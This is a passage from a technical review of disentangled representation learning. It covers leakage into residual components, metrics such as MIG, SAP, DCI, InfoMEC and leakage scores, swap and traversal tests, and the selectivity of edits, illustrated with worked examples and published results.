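A residual component can cause the opposite problem. It usually has many dimensions and no labels, so the reconstruction loss alone can push every kind of information into it. Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues point out that an ordinary VAE loss doesn't stop the decoder from getting all its information from the residual without using the named component. The named component can still predict its concept perfectly, because the concept loss doesn't depend on the decoder.

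To detect this during training, one can regularly replace the named components with those from another random example and decode the result. If the output barely changes, the decoder is ignoring them. Replacing the residual instead shows how much the output depends on it.

Zabounidis and colleagues propose the same two replacements for classifiers. They use CIFAR-100, whose 100 image classes form 20 groups of five, and treat the group as the concept. The residual should determine only which of the group's five classes is correct. A well-separated model should be right about 20% of the time when given the true group and a random residual, and about 5% of the time when given a random group and the true residual, since the random group is correct for one image in 20. If accuracy stays high in the second case, the residual also contains information about the group.

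The simplest fix is to make the residual smaller or put a heavier KL penalty on it, so that duplicating a named concept there raises the overall loss. If that hurts reconstruction, penalizing dependence between the residual and the named components is more selective. One can also train the named components first and add the residual later, as Concept-SAE does, or include swapped images in the loss so that the decoder has to use the named components. In TarDis, selecting fewer properties may also help. Inecik and colleagues warn that including all of them often mixes correlated properties and causes leakage into the residual.

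Making the residual too small brings back the problem in Cunningham's strings. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that extra information can be benign if it stays in a separate part that doesn't change when someone edits the concept. The residual therefore needs to be large enough to hold the information that the named concepts leave out. A practical way to choose its size is to start small and enlarge it until reconstruction stops improving much, checking at each size that replacing a named component still changes the output.

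## Measuring whether the components are independent

Total correlation and distance correlation measure dependence from the code alone, but the 45-degree code gets a perfect result on both. Most published scores therefore use data with known factors. They start from a table with a row for each latent dimension and a column for each factor. Each entry measures how much the dimension reveals about the factor. Ideally, every row and every column has a single large entry. The scores differ in how they fill in the table and how they reduce it to one number.

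### MIG and SAP

The mutual information gap (MIG) fills the table with mutual information. For K factors v₁ to v_K,

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the dimensions with the most and second most information about vₖ, and H is entropy. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best dimension for two reasons. If the axes are rotated, several dimensions share the information about a factor and the gap shrinks. It also shrinks if one dimension encodes the factor well and another duplicates it.

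Separated attribute predictability (SAP) uses the same gap with simpler entries:

SAP = (1/K) Σₖ [S₍₁₎ₖ − S₍₂₎ₖ].

For a numerical factor, S is the squared correlation between the dimension and the factor. For a categorical factor, S is the balanced accuracy of a classifier that only applies thresholds to that dimension.

Both scores compare entries within a column, so they can miss a dimension that holds several factors. Suppose one dimension has 80 distinct values, one for each combination of ten colours and eight sizes, and the other dimensions are empty. MIG is then at its maximum of 1. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in SAP. *FAVAE* (2019) describes the same problem with MIG on simple data, where a large β gathered all the factors in one dimension and the score rose.

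### DCI and InfoMEC

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, introduced three separate scores, known together as DCI. They train a probe, a model that predicts the factors from the whole code. From the probe they derive Rᵢⱼ, the relative importance of dimension i for predicting factor j, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. With L dimensions and K factors, the scores are:

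- Disentanglement of dimension i: Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ. It is 1 if the dimension matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them.
- Completeness of factor j: Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ. It is 1 if a single dimension predicts the factor and 0 if all dimensions contribute equally.
- Informativeness of factor j: the probe's prediction error. Later work subtracts this error from 1, so that 1 is the best score.

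The overall disentanglement score weights each dimension by its total importance. The other two are plain averages.

InfoMEC, from *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), measures similar properties but fills the table with Nᵢⱼ = I(zᵢ; vⱼ)/H(vⱼ), the share of the uncertainty about factor j that dimension i removes:

- Modularity = [mean over i of (maxⱼ Nᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ) − 1/K] / (1 − 1/K).
- Compactness = [mean over j of (maxᵢ Nᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Nᵢⱼ) − 1/L] / (1 − 1/L).
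- Explicitness = the mean share of the uncertainty about each factor that a linear model removes when it receives the whole code. For a numerical factor, this is R².

Modularity corresponds to disentanglement and compactness to completeness. If a code has more active dimensions than factors, modularity and compactness can't both be perfect, because either some dimensions mix factors or some factor occupies several dimensions. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* prioritizes modularity. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) leaves compactness out of its definition of disentanglement, partly because enforcing it can make a code less useful.

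The two families of metrics often rank models similarly but can disagree. Across the models in the InfoMEC paper, the rank correlation was 0.80 between modularity and disentanglement, but only 0.59 between compactness and completeness. Averaged over four datasets, β-TCVAE scored higher than the quantized autoencoder QLAE on compactness (0.59 against 0.50) but lower on completeness (0.27 against 0.47).

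### A code rotated by 15 degrees

The scores also use very different scales. Take colour s₁ and size s₂ as independent standard normals again, but rotate the axes by only 15 degrees:

z₁ = 0.966 s₁ + 0.259 s₂, z₂ = −0.259 s₁ + 0.966 s₂.

The squared correlation with colour is 0.966² = 0.933 for z₁ and 0.067 for z₂. The gap between them is the same for size, so SAP is 0.866. For DCI, a linear probe recovers colour as 0.966 z₁ − 0.259 z₂. If importance is the absolute value of each weight, the two dimensions have relative importances of 0.79 and 0.21, which gives a disentanglement score of only 0.26.

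| Rotation | SAP | DCI disentanglement | InfoMEC modularity | InfoMEC explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15° | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 45° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three separation scores fall as the rotation grows, but a score of 0.5 means something different on each. Explicitness stays at 1 because a linear model can undo any rotation. The DCI score also depends on how one defines importance, and with squared weights the 15-degree code would score 0.65.

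The table omits MIG because its value here depends on the units. For Gaussians, Vu and colleagues give the mutual information as −½ ln(1 − S), where S is the squared correlation. The gap for colour is therefore 1.35 − 0.03 = 1.32 nats. Dividing by the entropy of a standard normal, 1.42 nats, would give a MIG of 0.93. If we measured colour in units a tenth as large, its entropy would rise to 3.72 nats and its MIG would fall to 0.35, even though the code hadn't changed.

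The mutual information gap (MIG) needs factors with discrete values, or continuous values sorted into bins. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) encodes 10,000 examples and sorts each dimension of the encoder's means into 20 bins, whereas Chen and colleagues used codes sampled with the encoder's noise, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The InfoMEC paper found that the choice of bins drastically changed its modularity and compactness scores. It instead uses an estimator based on distances between nearest neighbours, which gave nearly the same scores regardless of the number of neighbours.

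### Why these scores mislead for larger components

A component with several dimensions can get a poor score without any leakage. Suppose a two-dimensional colour component stores a hue angle h as (cos h, sin h), which avoids a jump where the angle wraps around, and a third dimension stores size. The two colour dimensions are equally informative about hue, so hue's gap is zero. Even if size scores 1, MIG is only 0.5. Modularity is 1, because no dimension contains information about more than one factor, but compactness drops to 0.63.

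Scores for single dimensions can also miss leakage. Suppose a texture component has two independent standard normal dimensions, a and b, which have the same sign for large objects and opposite signs for small ones. Size can't be predicted from either dimension alone, so every entry for size in the table is zero. But it can be determined exactly from the two together, and the decoder could use that information.

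Kumar and colleagues suggest grouping correlated dimensions and computing the SAP table for whole groups. Correlation would miss the groups in both examples, because cos h and sin h are uncorrelated, as are a and b. But in a model with read-out encoders, each component is already a group.

### A table of components and concepts

For whole components, the table has one row for each component and one column for each concept. To fill it in:

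1. Freeze the model and encode a labelled dataset that was not used to train it.
2. For every component and every concept, train a probe on part of the data to predict the concept from the whole component.
3. Test the probe on the rest. Rescale its accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction, or use R² for numerical concepts.
4. Repeat with several random seeds to see how much each entry varies.

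Consider a made-up result for three independent concepts:

| Component | Colour | Size | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour component | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Size component | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Shape component | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The diagonal entries measure how well each component encodes its own concept, and the off-diagonal entries measure leakage. We compute a gap for each concept by subtracting the largest other entry in its column from the diagonal entry. The gaps are 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91 for colour, 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 for size and 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 for shape, with an average of 0.77. MIG and SAP start from the largest entry in the column, wherever it is, but we start from the diagonal so that the gap is negative when the wrong component predicts a concept best.

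The rows show which component is least independent. The colour component has 0.95 of its row total of 1.27 in the colour column, or 75%, compared with 91% for the size component and 87% for the shape component. Swapping the colour components of two objects may also change their sizes, even though the average gap of 0.77 looks respectable, so it is better to publish the whole table than the average alone.

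A residual component needs a row too, but no column, because it has no concept of its own. High entries in its row mean it duplicates named concepts.

### Two leakage scores

The table above assumes that the concepts are independent. If they are correlated, a component that contains only its own concept will still predict other concepts. In the earlier example of 1,000 portraits, gender correctly predicts hair length for 900, so a component that contains only gender would still appear to leak information about hair length.

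Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, deal with this by subtracting the relationship that exists between the true labels. They study concept bottleneck models, with predicted concepts ĉ and a task label y. The interconcept leakage (ICL) between concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))),

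where c is the true label. In the portraits, gender and hair length each have an entropy of 1 bit and share 0.53 bits. If the predicted concepts share 0.70 on the same scale, the leakage is 0.17. If they share 0.53 or less, it is zero.

The concepts-task leakage (CTL) measures extra information about the task label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)]/H(y)).

Averaging over concepts or pairs of concepts gives each model one ICL score and one CTL score. Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another if both scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is clearly higher and the other clearly lower, their rule doesn't rank the models. An autoencoder has no task label, so only ICL applies directly. CTL can also be used if a user picks a label that the components should not reveal beyond what their concepts imply,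 such as the hospital that took an image.

#### How the scores were tested

Parisini and colleagues first checked models that cannot leak, which train the concept predictor separately and round its outputs to 0 or 1 before passing them on. CTL and ICL were both close to zero for these models, but an earlier measure, the oracle impurity score (OIS), was not. OIS trains a small network to predict each concept from each component, which gives a table much like the one above. The score is the overall size of the difference between this table and the same table computed with true labels. Every deviation counts as impurity, so random variation between these networks raises the score instead of cancelling out.

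The researchers then compared models that scored the same on ordinary measures. Two models of Shapes3D images both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no task accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL correctly ranked the second model as leakier.

Finally, they computed how strongly each leakage score correlated with this loss of accuracy across many models. They used bird photographs, images of skin lesions, and synthetic data with weakly and strongly correlated concepts.

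| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table, weak correlation | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| dSprites, uncorrelated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Shapes3D, uncorrelated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Synthetic table, strong correlation | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, correlated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, correlated | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

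CTL did better than OIS every time. Parisini and colleagues say that ICL, their other score, did too, but it was slightly behind OIS in three of the eight rows. It is unsurprising that CTL did best, because the outcome to be predicted was a loss of accuracy on the task.

ICL is also flawed when the predicted concepts are continuous, because its formula divides by their entropy, which for a continuous variable depends on the units and can be negative. Multiplying every prediction by 10 would raise each entropy by 2.3 nats, which would change the score without changing any information. InfoMEC and CTL avoid this by dividing only by the entropy of a known label.

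#### Components with several dimensions

The subtraction doesn't work well for vectors. Estimates of mutual information have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the value for two single labels from the value for two 16-dimensional components mixes leakage with bias. For vectors, Parisini and colleagues instead average I(zᵢ; cⱼ)/H(cⱼ) over pairs of different concepts. This ratio is the share of the uncertainty about concept j that component i removes. The average is an information-based version of the off-diagonal entries in the table of components and concepts. It can be used to compare models with components of the same size on the same data, but because it doesn't subtract the information the labels share, a value above zero doesn't prove leakage.

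Concept embedding models represent each concept as a vector. Stronger concept supervision made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the other concepts. In ordinary concept bottleneck models, stronger supervision had reduced leakage.

#### Guidelines for reducing leakage

Parisini and colleagues recommend the following steps, most of which address the causes of leakage described earlier:

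1. Train several classifiers to predict the task from the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If even flexible classifiers do badly, the list of concepts is incomplete. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
2. If only flexible classifiers do well, use a flexible one. A linear classifier for a nonlinear task increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.
3. Choose a representation no richer than the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, use 0 or 1, or a probability, instead of an unbounded number or a vector.
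4. Give the concept loss a fairly high weight, and use CTL and ICL to choose it. In the experiments, leakage fell as the weight rose but then levelled off above zero. With weights above about 10, models sometimes failed to learn the task or leaked more again.
5. Train a model without concepts as well, to see how much task accuracy the inputs allow.

For an autoencoder, the equivalent of the first step is to train a decoder on the true concept labels alone. The remaining error shows how much the residual component has to encode. The third step is harder to follow because hue or shape may need several dimensions. A separation penalty then has to keep the components separate, as a narrow representation otherwise would.

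### Data without known factors

Most real datasets have no labels to fill the columns of a table. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, put the features of the input there instead, such as the pixels of an image or the measurements in a spreadsheet. Their model, bfVAE, minimises

reconstruction error + β |KL − C| + γ × total correlation.

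C is the target amount of information in the code and rises from zero during training. The evaluation tools don't depend on this loss and also work with other VAEs.

Each training run may put the same property in a different dimension, so Lang and colleagues align the dimensions before averaging results, usually from ten runs. In each run, they use the dimensions' KL terms to separate informative dimensions from unused ones. The run with the most informative dimensions becomes the reference. They then correlate the feature profiles of its dimensions with those of another run. They match the pair with the highest correlation, set both dimensions aside, and repeat until no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold.

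Always taking the best remaining pair can give a poor overall match. Suppose dimension A of the reference correlates 0.90 with dimension a of another run and 0.85 with b, while dimension B correlates 0.80 with a and 0.10 with b. The procedure matches A with a, which leaves B with b at a correlation of only 0.10. Matching A with b and B with a would give 0.85 and 0.80. Lang and colleagues leave a comparison with methods that optimise the whole assignment to future work. As *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* explains, even a perfect alignment shows only that the runs agree, not that they found the true factors.

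#### Traversals and regression

Lang and colleagues fill the table in two ways. The first, called FVH-LT, runs latent traversals over a grid of values and computes the variance of every output feature. These variances, averaged over many inputs and all runs, are the table's entries. Each entry is roughly the decoder's squared derivative times the variance of the grid, so a wider grid gives larger entries.

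The second, DBSR-LS, predicts the encoder's mean for each dimension from the input features, without using the decoder. It uses a linear regression whose penalties set most coefficients to zero. The coefficients have two parts, one for features that several dimensions share and one for features specific to a dimension. The table contains only the absolute values of the specific part, so overlap that the regression assigned to the shared part may not appear in it.

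On white wine data, the traversal method linked one dimension to fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, and another mainly to density, alcohol, residual sugar and sulphur dioxide. A wine expert could name the first "acidity" without any labels. Lang and colleagues recommend the traversal method by default because the regression is linear and required too much computation for them on celebrity photographs and on data with 20,264 genes.

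#### The separation index

The latent space separation index (LSSI) reduces either table to a number between 0 and 1. If Aₖ is the row of absolute values for dimension k and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values,

LSSI = c₁c₂ × Σₖ<ⱼ ‖Aₖ − Aⱼ‖₁ / Σₖ<ⱼ (‖Aₖ‖₁ + ‖Aⱼ‖₁).

The fraction is 1 if no two dimensions affect the same feature and 0 if all dimensions have the same profile. To compute the two corrections, Lang and colleagues keep only the p largest entries, where p is the number of features. The factor c₁ is the share of features with at least one of these entries. The factor c₂ is (K_eff − 1)/(K_max − 1), capped at 1, where K_max is the largest number of informative dimensions in any run. K_eff is 1/Σπₖ², where πₖ is dimension k's share of the sum of the kept entries. K_eff is near 1 if one dimension dominates.

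Suppose two dimensions have the profiles (3, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1). They don't overlap, so the fraction is 1, and every feature has a large entry, so c₁ is 1. The dimensions' shares are 5/8 and 3/8, which gives K_eff = 64/34 = 1.88 and c₂ = 0.88. The index is therefore 0.88. An index of 1, which Lang and colleagues describe as perfect separation, also requires the dimensions to have equally strong effects.

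The index can detect the 45-degree code if colour and size affect different features. Each mixed dimension then changes both features equally, so the two profiles are identical and the index is 0. But if two factors affect the same features to the same extent, a code with perfectly separate dimensions also scores 0. This is a serious limitation for images, where moving an object and enlarging it change many of the same pixels.

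With the traversal method, bfVAE scored 0.89 and 0.91 on two synthetic tables with known factors, but 0.18 on handwritten digits, 0.12 on celebrity photographs and 0.08 on gene activity. Lang and colleagues note that genes often take part in several processes, so a low score on gene data doesn't necessarily mean the code is badly separated. The index is more useful for comparing models on the same data than as an absolute measure.

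Even such comparisons need care. Lang and colleagues report that the index rises consistently with two older scores that use known factors. However, on the smaller synthetic table, the β-VAE had the lowest index of six models (0.37) but the third-highest Kim and Mnih score (0.89). With the regression method, the same β-VAE had an index of 0.91.

### What can distort a score

A gap near zero can mean that two dimensions share a factor or that neither contains any information about it. In the 45-degree code, the squared correlations with colour are both 0.5. In a code of pure noise, which a β-VAE can produce when β is too high, they are both 0. SAP is zero for both codes. Reporting either the largest entry in each column or informativeness distinguishes the two cases.

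Unused dimensions cause a related problem. Correlation and mutual information ignore scale, so a dimension whose values hardly vary can still appear informative. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* found two such dimensions in a β-TCVAE trained on MPI3D. They seemed to carry substantial information about background colour and camera height, but varying them didn't change the decoded images. InfoMEC therefore removes any continuous dimension whose range is less than a twentieth of the largest range. For a β-VAE trained on rendered rooms, this raised modularity from 0.47 to 0.71, a bigger difference than there is between many competing methods.

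The strength of the probe can change the result as much as the code does. In the texture example, a linear probe on a and b would predict the size no better than guessing, while a small neural network could learn to compare their signs. A low entry from a weak probe therefore doesn't rule out leakage. A weak probe can also make a code look better separated than it is. The DCI scores in the InfoMEC paper came from decision trees and changed greatly with the trees' maximum depth. Shallow trees can use only a few dimensions, which probably makes each factor seem to depend on fewer dimensions than it does.

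In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) propose plotting a probe's prediction error against its capacity, such as the depth of its trees or the size of its network. They add a score for how easy the information is to use, which is 1 if the simplest probe already reaches the lowest error. For autoencoders trained on MPI3D, informativeness was 0.99 with ten dimensions and 1.0 with 500, but ease of use rose from 0.72 to 0.93. They attribute this partly to linear probes having more parameters when the code is larger. The same effect can make a large residual seem to leak more than a small component when both contain the same information. To check for leakage, one should increase the probe's capacity until its accuracy on new data stops improving.

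In the portrait example, correlated test data makes leakage look worse than it is. If the probe's training and test sets each contain equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and hair length, the probe can predict hair length from a clean gender component with only about 50% accuracy, instead of 90%. Accuracy clearly above 50% then indicates real leakage. But the two rare combinations have only 50 portraits each, so a balanced set without repeats has at most 200 portraits. Even if all 200 could be used for testing, the measured accuracy would vary by about 3.5 percentage points by chance, which could hide a small leak.

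## Testing whether a component means what its name says

A component can be independent of all the others and still have the wrong name. The 45-degree code has a total correlation of zero, yet its first dimension follows colour and size equally. It is also easy to do well on some scores that use known factors. The original β-VAE score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts which factor paired images share, given the differences between their codes. In *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021), three models had almost perfect scores on drawings of simple shapes, but generally only two of the five factors looked well learned in the traversals, and even those might have been mixed. Kim and Mnih point out that the classifier can reach 100% even if the code fails to separate one of the factors, because it can predict that factor whenever all the others have changed.

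A component must meet two conditions to match its name. Its value should track only the named concept as the image changes, which depends on the encoder. Changing its value should change only that concept in the output, which depends on the decoder. In Shu and colleagues' example, where only colour is labelled, the colour component meets the first condition but not the second, because changing it could also change the size.

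### Interpretability as alignment

*GlanceNets* defines the first promise precisely. Marconato and colleagues assume that the user's own concepts are hidden from the model, but that the user understands some of the factors behind the data, such as shape and position in dSprites. Those factors can then stand in for the user's concepts. A set of latent dimensions is aligned with them if the map from factors to dimensions meets two conditions:

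- Disentanglement: each of these factors has its own dimension, and fixing the factor is enough to fix that dimension, whatever values the other factors take.
- Monotonicity: the dimension always rises, or always falls, as its factor rises.

The map may therefore reorder the factors, rescale them, reverse their direction, stretch part of their range or copy one factor into several dimensions. It must not mix factors, because users would struggle to interpret a blend of head tilt, hair colour and nose size.

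Monotonicity rules out a size component that places large objects between small and medium ones. A score based on mutual information would miss this problem, but a linear measure detects it. If small, medium and large objects are equally common and the component assigns them the values 0, 2 and 1, its squared correlation with size is only 0.25. Monotonicity is too strict for hue, which is circular, and for categories without an order, so Marconato and colleagues allow users to relax it in such cases.

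To measure the first condition, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* uses interventions on the factors. For a factor gᵢ and a dimension zⱼ, Marconato and colleagues compute

the average over gᵢ of max d( p(zⱼ | do(gᵢ)), p(zⱼ | do(gᵢ, g₋ᵢ)) ),

where the maximum is over all settings g₋ᵢ of the other factors, "do" means setting a factor by hand, and d is a divergence between distributions. If zⱼ is a clean size component, fixing the size and changing everything else has no effect on it, so the result is zero. In the 45-degree code, fixing the size and raising the colour by 2 moves z₁ by 1.41.

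Setting factors by hand breaks the correlations between them. In the 1,000 portraits, a clean component for hair length has different averages for women and men, but its value wouldn't change if someone changed the gender in a portrait and kept the hair the same. Leakage scores based on observed data have to correct for such correlations, whereas this measure doesn't. However, it requires a program that can generate every combination of factors, or at least real examples of the rare combinations.

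### GlanceNets and unfamiliar inputs

A GlanceNet is a VAE whose concept dimensions, z_c, also feed a linear classifier for a task label y. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z_c)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|y)) − γ × concept loss.

The concept loss is the one Locatello and colleagues used to tie dimensions to a few labels. The prior p(z|y) has a separate Gaussian for each class, and the mean of each Gaussian is the prototype of its class.

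Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA, with concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. GlanceNets had higher alignment, measured with a linear version of DCI, in 13 of the 15 comparisons. When all the training images had labels, their alignment on CelebA was almost 8 percentage points higher, but both kinds of model predicted the concepts about equally well, so concept accuracy would not have shown the difference.

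Alignment on the training data doesn't guarantee that a component keeps its meaning on other data. To test this, Marconato and colleagues repeated an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. They trained models on only handwritten 4s and 5s, with one dimension for "4" and one for "5". They encoded the other eight digits and trained a linear classifier to tell even digits from odd ones from those two dimensions alone. Neither concept applies to these digits, so the classifier should do no better than guessing. They defined leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy.

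Leakage was about 28% for the concept bottleneck model, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64%. It was about 30% for a GlanceNet without protection against unfamiliar inputs, so the better-aligned architecture didn't reduce leakage. More labels for 4s and 5s wouldn't help either, because other digits resemble these two in shape to different degrees.

The full GlanceNet rejects an input if either of these checks fails:

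1. The reconstruction error must be below a threshold that 95% of training images meet.
2. The code must lie close enough to the prototype of some class. For each class, the permitted distance again covers 95% of the training images.

Together, the checks reject at most 10% of the training images. They rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and leakage fell to about 2%.

Most of this reduction occurs because the experiment gave each rejected image a random label, which contributed no leakage on average. Even if the remaining 15% of images had leaked as much as before, total leakage would have fallen from 30% to 4.5%. Rejection stops people from relying on a misleading code, but it doesn't reduce the leakage in the code itself.

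A component's name holds only for inputs like those used to test it, as a second experiment shows. Marconato and colleagues trained models on dSprites images in which the object's shape, size and rotation varied but its position barely changed. When the position later varied, a classifier could read information about it from the shape, size and rotation dimensions. This leakage was 80% for the bottleneck model, 98% for the GlanceNet without rejection, and negligible for the GlanceNet with rejection.

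### Traversals and swap tests

Alignment is a property of the encoder. Even a perfectly aligned colour component would be useless for editing if the decoder took the colour from the residual component. The remaining tests therefore change the code and examine the decoder's output.

A traversal takes four steps:

1. Encode several images that differ from one another.
2. Measure how widely the chosen dimension varies over the dataset.
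3. Decode a series of codes that covers this range, with all other dimensions fixed.
4. Ask someone who doesn't know the proposed name to describe what changes.

The range in step 2 affects the result. Many traversals run from −3 to 3, but if a dimension has a standard deviation of 0.1, a value of 3 is 30 standard deviations from its mean. The decoder never received such values in training, so a dramatic change in its output there means little. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a range of three standard deviations on either side of each dimension's mean, taking the standard deviation to be the larger of the spread of the encoder's means and the typical encoder noise.

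A swap test takes its new values from real examples, so each component stays within its normal range:

1. Choose random pairs of test examples that differ in several concepts.
2. Exchange one component within each pair and decode both codes.
3. Use a classifier for every concept on the decoded examples.
4. Count how often the swapped concept matches the example that supplied the component, and how often each other concept stays the same.

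The published swaps from the invertible interpretation network lack the last two steps, so readers have to judge them by eye. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, ran the whole procedure on six models, using video and audio data. They also show why pictures alone can mislead. In one example, swapping the hair colour of two cartoon figures should have produced purple hair, but one model produced green. A reader who saw only another pair, or another attribute, would have missed this failure. They therefore agree with Kim and Mnih that pictures help to spot failures but not to compare models.

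The results also suggest that scores computed from the code are poor predictors of how well a model performs on swaps. Among the six models, the β-VAE came second on a modularity score (0.26) but last on the swap score (0.66). Another model, SKD, came last on modularity (0.14) but second on swaps (0.69). The two swap scores are too close to rank the models firmly, but modularity clearly didn't predict them.

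For data without labels, Barami and colleagues use a vision-language model as the classifier. On 100 real videos of people talking, its labels matched human labels every time for sex, 92% of the time for background, 84% for hair colour and 63% for shirt colour. Many apparent changes in shirt colour would therefore be classification errors. A useful check is to run the model several times on the same unedited video, or on copies with slight changes in brightness, and count how often the label changes.

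The best of the six models did poorly on these videos, so a model that swaps well on cartoons may not do so on real people. When the sex was swapped, the intended change was partly visible, but the picture was blurry and the background also changed.

### Measuring selectivity

An intervention sets a component to a chosen value, so we can compare the intended change with the side effects. The procedure is:

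1. Train a separate classifier or regressor for every concept on real labelled examples. It shouldn't share weights with the autoencoder, whose own encoder could miss a change that people would see.
2. Encode a test example, decode it without any edit and record every classifier's output. Starting from the reconstruction keeps ordinary reconstruction errors out of the result.
3. Change one component by an amount that is common in the data, and decode again.
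4. Record the absolute change in every classifier's output.
5. Average over many examples and repeat for every component.

The changes have to be averaged as absolute values because side effects in opposite directions can cancel. If editing the colour makes half the objects larger and the other half smaller, the signed changes in size can average to zero.

The made-up results below come from edits meant to change each concept by one standard deviation. The entries are average absolute changes, also in standard deviations.

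| Edited component | Colour | Size | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Size | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Tilt | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Editing the colour component changes the colour by the intended amount, but it also changes the size by 0.40 and the tilt by 0.10. Selectivity is the intended change divided by the sum of the unintended ones:

1.00 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 2.0.

The size component has a selectivity of 0.90/0.10 = 9.0, and the tilt component has a selectivity of 0.80/0.15 = 5.3. At a selectivity of 1, the side effects add up to as much as the intended change. The code rotated by 45 degrees has this selectivity, because raising z₁ by 1 raises colour and size by 0.71 each. The code rotated by 15 degrees has a selectivity of 0.966/0.259 = 3.7.

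A component that changes its own concept by 0.10 and the others by 0.01 in total has a selectivity ratio of 10 but is almost useless, so the intended change should appear next to the ratio. Adding concepts to the table can only lower the ratio, so ratios are comparable only when they use the same list of concepts. The classifiers can also make side effects appear where there are none. If the size classifier was trained on data in which red objects were usually large, it may predict a larger object when only the colour has changed. Training it on balanced data reduces this risk, and testing it on real images that differ only in colour can reveal the problem.

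### Separate detection without separate control

*From Isolation to Entanglement* applies this kind of test to language models. The researchers used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the hidden activity of two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

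The features looked well separated as detectors. Most responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from them. But their completeness was low, since a classifier generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could. The researchers therefore expected that changing a single feature might affect its own concept too little, but wouldn't affect other concepts much.

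To test this, they took the feature that correlated most strongly with each concept value and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. The intended concept became more likely, but the log-odds of many others changed too. Average selectivity, calculated with the same ratio as above, ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the autoencoders in the main results. On average, then, the side effects added up to more than the intended effect in every autoencoder. Each sum covers seven to nine values of other concepts, so a typical single side effect was smaller than the intended one. Some individual features were much more selective than average, scoring up to 1.29.

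The researchers also changed two features at once. The combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Features can act without interfering with one another even if each affects several concepts. In the table above, editing colour and size together could change the size by exactly 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.30, but the colour component would be no more selective.

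Additive side effects may be easier to correct. If the 0.40 change in size is always an increase, and effects grow in proportion to the edit, adding a size edit of −0.44 to each colour edit would keep the size constant. This amounts to finding a better direction in the code, but it wouldn't work for side effects that vary between examples.

The experiment has limits. Five times the highest observed value is a very strong edit, and weaker edits might be more selective. A 2025 study by Arad and others found that the feature that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. The sentences were also simple and varied in only four labelled ways. Still, the result contradicts the common assumption that a feature that detects one concept will control only that concept.

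### From images to tables

Most of the evidence so far comes from images, and Roy and colleagues found that it may not apply to other data. They trained five kinds of VAE on dSprites and on four tables covering personal incomes, credit defaults, bank marketing and wine quality, using three seeds for each combination, for a total of 75 models. They then traced causal circuits, which are the latent dimensions and encoder paths that carry information about a group of features to the output. Their main measure, causal effect strength, is the average change in the output when one dimension varies over its usual range.

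For the β-VAE, this strength averaged 0.133 on dSprites and 0.043 on the tables. On the income data, it was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for an ordinary VAE. Changing any dimension of that β-VAE had almost no effect on the output, so naming its dimensions could not have been useful. Its reconstruction error was also twice that of the ordinary VAE.

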